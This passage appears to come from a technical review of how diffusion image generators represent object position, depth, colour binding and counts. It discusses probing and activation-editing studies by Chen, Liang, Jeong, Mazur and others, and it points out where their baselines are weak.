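Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If two regions have 100 pixels each and share 85, the score is 170/200 = 0.85. The stricter measure in *GAN Dissection* would give 85/115 ≈ 0.74.

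At the last step, the salient-object probe scored 0.85 on average. On a network of the same design with random weights, the best score was 0.30. The average depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random network.

The probe could outline the salient object at the second denoising step, and scores hardly improved after the fifth, although the picture still looked like noise to a person. Chen and colleagues also applied the probes to a layer of Stable Diffusion's VAE to check whether the compressed image already contained the information in a form that was easy to read out.

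| Step | Network probed | Salient object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | VAE | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 15 | Diffusion network | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | VAE | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The starting noise and the prompt determine the final picture, so information about its layout is present from the start. By the fifth step, the diffusion network has made this information readable by a linear probe, which the VAE's layer does not do. This is good evidence for the second grade.

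### Moving the foreground object

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted each object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the frozen probe predicted the shifted outline. They then let the model finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise.

Over 1,855 edits, the median Dice score between the intended outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69. The baseline, the original picture, scored 0.46 because the shifted outline still overlapped the object's old position. A similar edit to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The model therefore uses its encoding of the foreground's position, which meets the fourth grade. However, the baseline involved no edit, so it does not show what an equally large change in a random direction would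 do.

The 0.46 baseline also indicates how large the objects were. A square that still overlaps itself this much after such a shift has sides of about 326 pixels and covers about 40% of a 512 × 512 picture. For an object of that size, a probe that marked the entire picture as the object would score about 0.58. The random network's 0.30 was therefore probably too weak a baseline, though 0.85 is well above both.

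These probes do not distinguish individual objects from one another. If two dogs stand in the foreground, the correct label for both is "salient object", so the probe cannot indicate which dog a location belongs to. The outline score also does not measure whether the rest of the picture stayed the same.

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues copied an object's depth map to another place in the encoded scene, and a second object appeared there in the finished picture. When they increased the second object's encoded depth, it looked farther away and was sometimes smaller or more blurred. They edited these examples by hand and did not report an overall success rate.

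### Position in small diffusion models

There is little evidence about how generators trained on rendered scenes represent several objects. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined internal representations in a fully controlled setting, but most of their images contain only one blurred spot on a 32 × 32 canvas. The model receives the spot's x and y coordinates and learns to draw it there.

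A model could learn an object's x and y coordinates separately or jointly. With N positions in each direction, separate encodings require about 2N cases, while a joint encoding requires N². The two are hard to tell apart on an ordinary canvas because both form a flat plane. Liang and colleagues therefore joined opposite edges of the canvas, so that x and y each form a circle. If the network encodes them separately, the circles lie in different planes and together occupy four dimensions. A joint encoding could fit in three dimensions, as the surface of a ring.

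The network encoded x and y in nearly perpendicular directions, which is evidence that it encoded them separately. It also encoded different values of x in nearly perpendicular directions, more like separate categories than points on a continuous scale.

This affected what the models could draw. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a model on images that were each the sum of a vertical and a horizontal stripe, leaving out every image in which either stripe was near the middle. When they asked for a vertical stripe in the missing range and a horizontal one outside it, the model placed only the horizontal stripe correctly. Adding single stripes at every position to the training set solved the problem. However, a model trained only on single stripes tended to draw one stripe when asked for two.

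These results show that a diffusion model can separate two attributes of one object, which Greff and colleagues call disentanglement, but not that it can separate objects from each other. The model also received x and y as separate inputs, so part of the separation came from the task.

### Several objects in rendered scenes

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on MOSAIC, a set of rendered scenes. They tested only the finished pictures, using classifiers trained to recognise colours, counts and positions.

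In one task, the models had to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. Accuracy was above 90% with 2,000 to 100,000 training images. With half of the 100 colour pairs held out of training, the models still did better than on the other tasks, and they mostly confused similar colours.

Binding is easier in the colour task than with a caption because the model received the sphere's colour and the cube's colour as separate inputs, so it did not have to match colours to shapes. The held-out cases were also new pairs of familiar objects, which CLIP had handled far better than new combinations of colour and shape.

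Counting was harder. With 2,000 training images, the models reached almost perfect accuracy by memorising. Accuracy fell sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 images and recovered at 100,000. Restricting the objects to fixed regions of the picture helped at every dataset size. When Jeong and colleagues used scenes with ten kinds of realistic object and held out pairs of kinds from training, the models often drew only one of the two requested objects.

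A MOSAIC model would be well suited to the missing internal test. A researcher could edit the activations to change the cube from red to blue, then use the existing classifiers to check that the cube had changed and the sphere had not.

### Counts and features in text-to-image models

Large generators have trouble with counting too. *CountSteer* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion v1.5 fails almost completely when a prompt specifies more than four objects. The approximate layout and number of objects begin to appear in the first few steps, and changing the model's attention during the first ten steps improved the count. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the model determines the foreground's position early.

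*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on synthetic images, the starting noise determined the layout more than the requested number did. The number of objects may therefore depend on where the noise makes them likely to appear, without the model storing a count. The paper also reports that larger models and more data did not improve counting and could make it worse. However, Jeong and colleagues saw a recovery at 100,000 images, so how much data can help remains unsettled.

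More recently, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced how FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer, computes its internal features. They trained networks to imitate some of its layers using a small number of active features at a time. This let them calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one, and they tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features while the model generated a picture. In ten of the experiments, people compared the pictures without knowing which had been edited.

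One set of experiments tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Editing features chosen from the traced connections corrected the colour more often than editing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than editing features that were active at the same time. This is evidence of the fourth grade, that the model uses the features. Mazur and colleagues also propose candidate mechanisms for binding, but they describe the search for these cases as exploratory. Their edits also scale a feature at every position in the picture, so editing a feature for red cars would affect every red car at once, as with the door units in a GAN.
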